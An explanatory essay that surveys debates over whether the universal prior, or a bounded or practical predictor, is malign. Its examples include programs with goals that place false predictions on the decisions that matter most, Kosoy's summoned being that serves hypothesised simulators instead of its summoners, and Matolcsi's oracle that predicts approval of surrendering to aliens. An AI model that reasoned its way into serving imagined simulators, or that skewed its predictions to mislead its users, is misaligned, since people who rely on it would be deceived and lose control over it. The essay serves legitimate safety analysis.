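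The reader who proposed the limits did not mind that they would rule out the simulation. This reader argued that most science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that take less computation, and that a predictor can use those. The critic answered that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity, not by the complexity of the approximations they use to work out its consequences. The theory of evolution is simple even though simulating evolution is not. The critic also asked what would ensure that a predictor's hypotheses work in new situations and have no goals of their own if they aren't meant to describe reality.

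The proposer relied on the error bound for the unlimited prior, applied to a smaller set of programs. The critic replied that a program with goals could also predict very well on average while choosing its errors carefully. It could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction, or make false predictions only about actions that nobody was likely to take. The critic offered about $400 for a post showing that the bound ruled this out.

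The critic is right, because this bound, like the one for the unlimited prior, doesn't limit when errors occur. With a 128-bit program, it allows 19 predictions that give the correct bit only a 1 per cent probability, and all of them could fall on the few decisions that matter most. The proposer also conceded that the bound assumes programs can do nothing but print predictions, whereas a program on a real machine might interfere with the hardware.

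They also disagreed about whether the search would find a program that does its own learning. The proposer thought such a program would almost never be the shortest way to make a given set of predictions, because it would contain both a general learning method and whatever model that method found. The critic thought a learning method could easily be shorter than a description of a fairly complex world. This seems plausible, because the program doesn't have to contain the finished model if it can work it out from the data. But a short program that learns doesn't need to have goals, and neither reader showed that it would.

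The limits make the predictor computable but not practical. Trying every candidate takes up to 2^N × T steps. Hutter gives the same order of computation time for an agent designed to outperform every agent limited to time t and size l. A supercomputer that performs 3 × 10^25 steps in a year could run every 40-bit program for about 3 × 10^13 steps, but 40 bits is only five characters of text. A predictor that people can build has to use a method other than exhaustive search, so results about exhaustive search don't automatically apply to it.

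### The agents can't compute the prior either

The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in 2024 that the simulated agents, who live in a computable universe, can't calculate the universal prior, and so can't simulate anyone who does. No Turing machine can simulate the user's world if it contains a device that calculates the prior exactly. If the user's world is computable, the user must be relying on an approximation, and Christiano's argument must also show that agents who study the approximation can work out how to influence it.

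That step is difficult because a useful approximation has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it has to cut off or penalise slow programs. The agents live in a very slow program, so they might have almost no effect on such an approximation, even though they could affect the universal prior, which nobody can use.

Timing is also a problem. If the user's approximation is powerful enough to run the agents' universe, agents who simulate the user are simulating someone who simulates them. Each simulation runs more slowly than the world that contains it, because that world also has stars, planets and other matter that do no simulating. By the time the agents' simulation reached the moment the user reads their output, that moment would be far in their own past.

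Defenders of Christiano's argument replied that the agents don't need a complete simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess what will make a government trust one adviser over another, and act on that guess, without simulating the government. Chess programs face a similar regress, since each player has to think about what the other is thinking, but they still find good moves when they treat moves deep in the game as random.

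But nostalgebraist doubted that small errors would stay small. In some physical problems, a tiny effect changes the whole outcome, as when a calculation leaves out the very thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing and gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The agents' approximation of the user would contain the user's approximation of the agents, which would contain a still rougher approximation of the user. Nobody has calculated whether the errors in such a series shrink or grow.

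One formal tool for this kind of self-reference is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. It avoids contradictions by giving some answers at random. A sceptic argued that this randomness would prevent the agents from sending a message. If the agents always did the opposite of what the oracle predicted, the oracle could only stay consistent by answering at random, just as the only stable strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random. A defender replied that most situations are less extreme. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with the oracle's answers, the oracle has supplied 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify the action. They agreed that settling the question would require a precise model, which neither of them wrote.

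The objection works against agents who must simulate the user exactly, but not against agents who can make good guesses. It also shows that a life-bearing program contributes nothing to the approximation if the user's computer can't run it long enough to print something, whatever the program's weight under the true prior. A user who relied on brute force would therefore have to run a single program for at least 10^41 steps before evolved agents of this kind could have any influence.

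### Reasoning about universes without running them

Kosoy thinks a lack of computing power gives much less protection than this suggests. In her review, published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she writes that the argument's use of Solomonoff's method creates an illusion that the method is to blame. People know roughly how long stars live without simulating them atom by atom. An intelligent predictor might similarly estimate which kinds of simple universe produce civilisations, and what those civilisations tend to want. Kosoy calls this study metacosmology.

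She illustrates it with a story. To save their world, wizards summon a highly intelligent being that strongly wants to help whoever summoned it. The being soon understands the laws of this world, but they don't explain why it is itself and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. It finds an explanation in metacosmology. Many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one and would concentrate on the summoned being's point of view. The being concludes that these civilisations are its true summoners, and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

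According to Kosoy, a predictor can reach such a conclusion only if it prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough to do metacosmology, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. She calls the last property cartesianism. Each hypothesis then needs a bridge rule, which connects the physical world to what the predictor observes and serves the same purpose as a read-out rule. Hypotheses about simulators have an advantage because they need fewer bits for this rule. Kosoy thinks it is dangerous to rely on a predictor being unable to do metacosmology, since a more capable one might be able to.

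In this version the predictor never performs the 10^41 steps, so a time limit on its programs doesn't remove the problem. The difficulty of evolution still matters, but only as evidence about how common the agents are.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) makes the argument without the universal prior. David Matolcsi imagines an honest artificial oracle whose only aim is to predict observations. People ask it whether their president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with an alien civilisation or of accepting its demands. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation. But simulating one oracle at one important moment requires little computation, so the oracle reasons that most oracles in its position are probably in simulations. It then estimates that most civilisations able to run such simulations have values closer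 to the aliens' than to humanity's. These simulators would show the oracle an approving president if it recommended surrender, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

Matolcsi thinks the main error is asking for probabilities when the importance of a decision varies so much. A choice in the real world might affect a large part of a universe, while the same choice in a small simulation affects almost nothing. Someone who weighted each possibility by what was at stake would act mostly as if the world were real, even while thinking it probably wasn't. This rule is sensible for people who decide for themselves, but it doesn't protect people who ask an oracle for a bare probability and then follow it. Matolcsi adds that probably none of this matters in practice in the medium term.

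### Would a predictor believe it?

One reader of Kosoy's review thought her summoned being reasoned very unlike a human, because people usually give more weight to what is concrete and close at hand than to abstract argument. No theory of simulations would persuade this reader to stab a family member. Kosoy replied that people do accept strange actions for good reasons, as when a surgeon cuts a patient open. Someone who was highly confident that the stabbing would send the whole family to heaven, and that refusing would send them to hell, might see the stabbing the same way.

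The reader doubted that anyone could reach that confidence, and found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any argument of this kind, because the whole method might be mistaken. Kosoy attributed this doubt to ignorance of metacosmology. Doubt would be much harder to maintain if the theory explained the exact values of physical constants as the values simulators prefer, and nothing else explained them.

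The reader also suggested an AI system that avoids plans it finds good in some ways and bad in others, and asks its supervisors for guidance. Kosoy objected that a system which stopped at every small conflict would never do anything. If it ignored conflicts below some threshold, the hypotheses about simulators would dominate, because for a cartesian predictor they are "astronomically much more likely". In a related discussion, another reader said that a threshold of one in a billion works only if the harmless hypothesis is at most about 30 bits longer than the harmful ones.

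Kosoy's proposed remedy is to get rid of bridge rules. In late 2021, she and Alexander Appel published a theory with this aim, infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the physical world without giving the predictor's observations a special place. AXRP's podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives a technical overview. Kosoy says the theory removes the huge advantage of hypotheses about simulators but not the hypotheses themselves. The reader who raised the 30-bit limit doubted that it would remove enough of the advantage.

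That reader also thought it a sign of poor design for a predictor to run a hypothesis much more intelligent than itself, since it could use the same computation to think better. Kosoy answered that the predictor reasons about the agents without running them. The reader agreed that this was less wasteful, but still found it strange to learn about the world by studying how other agents would reason about it, when the predictor could apply the same lessons directly.

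Kosoy's argument requires abstract reasoning to produce a confident and specific conclusion, but the available estimates are far too uncertain for that. Nobody knows which simple laws allow intelligence to evolve, and guesses about the length of a read-out rule differ by dozens or hundreds of bits. Suppose a predictor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that hypotheses about simulators have a 50-bit advantage, and a 90 per cent chance that they have a 50-bit disadvantage. Its overall probability of being in a simulation is then about 10 per cent, and a larger possible advantage would barely change this because the predictor would still doubt the theory. A much better theory could remove that doubt, but nobody has produced one.

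The predictor must also work out what the simulators want. A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that this is impossible, because the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any values. Wyeth thought the values of civilisations that run simulations might have regularities that would push predictions in a common direction. Even a weak regularity could matter to a predictor already confident it was in a simulation. Without any regularity, the predictor would have no reason to change any particular answer.

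Kosoy's critic has to show that a trained system would be as reluctant as people are to act on such arguments, and would stay that reluctant as it became more capable. The critic thought designers might achieve this by making the system averse to revising its whole picture of the world because of them, but conceded that this might not be enough for a superintelligent system. The critic also asked why a system with humanlike priors would accept an argument that Kosoy herself would presumably reject on reflection. This is a good question if designers can give a system such priors. The critic expected designers to have little detailed control over the hypotheses a trained system considers, but Kosoy thought they would have that control because they write the code that makes some hypotheses work better than others.
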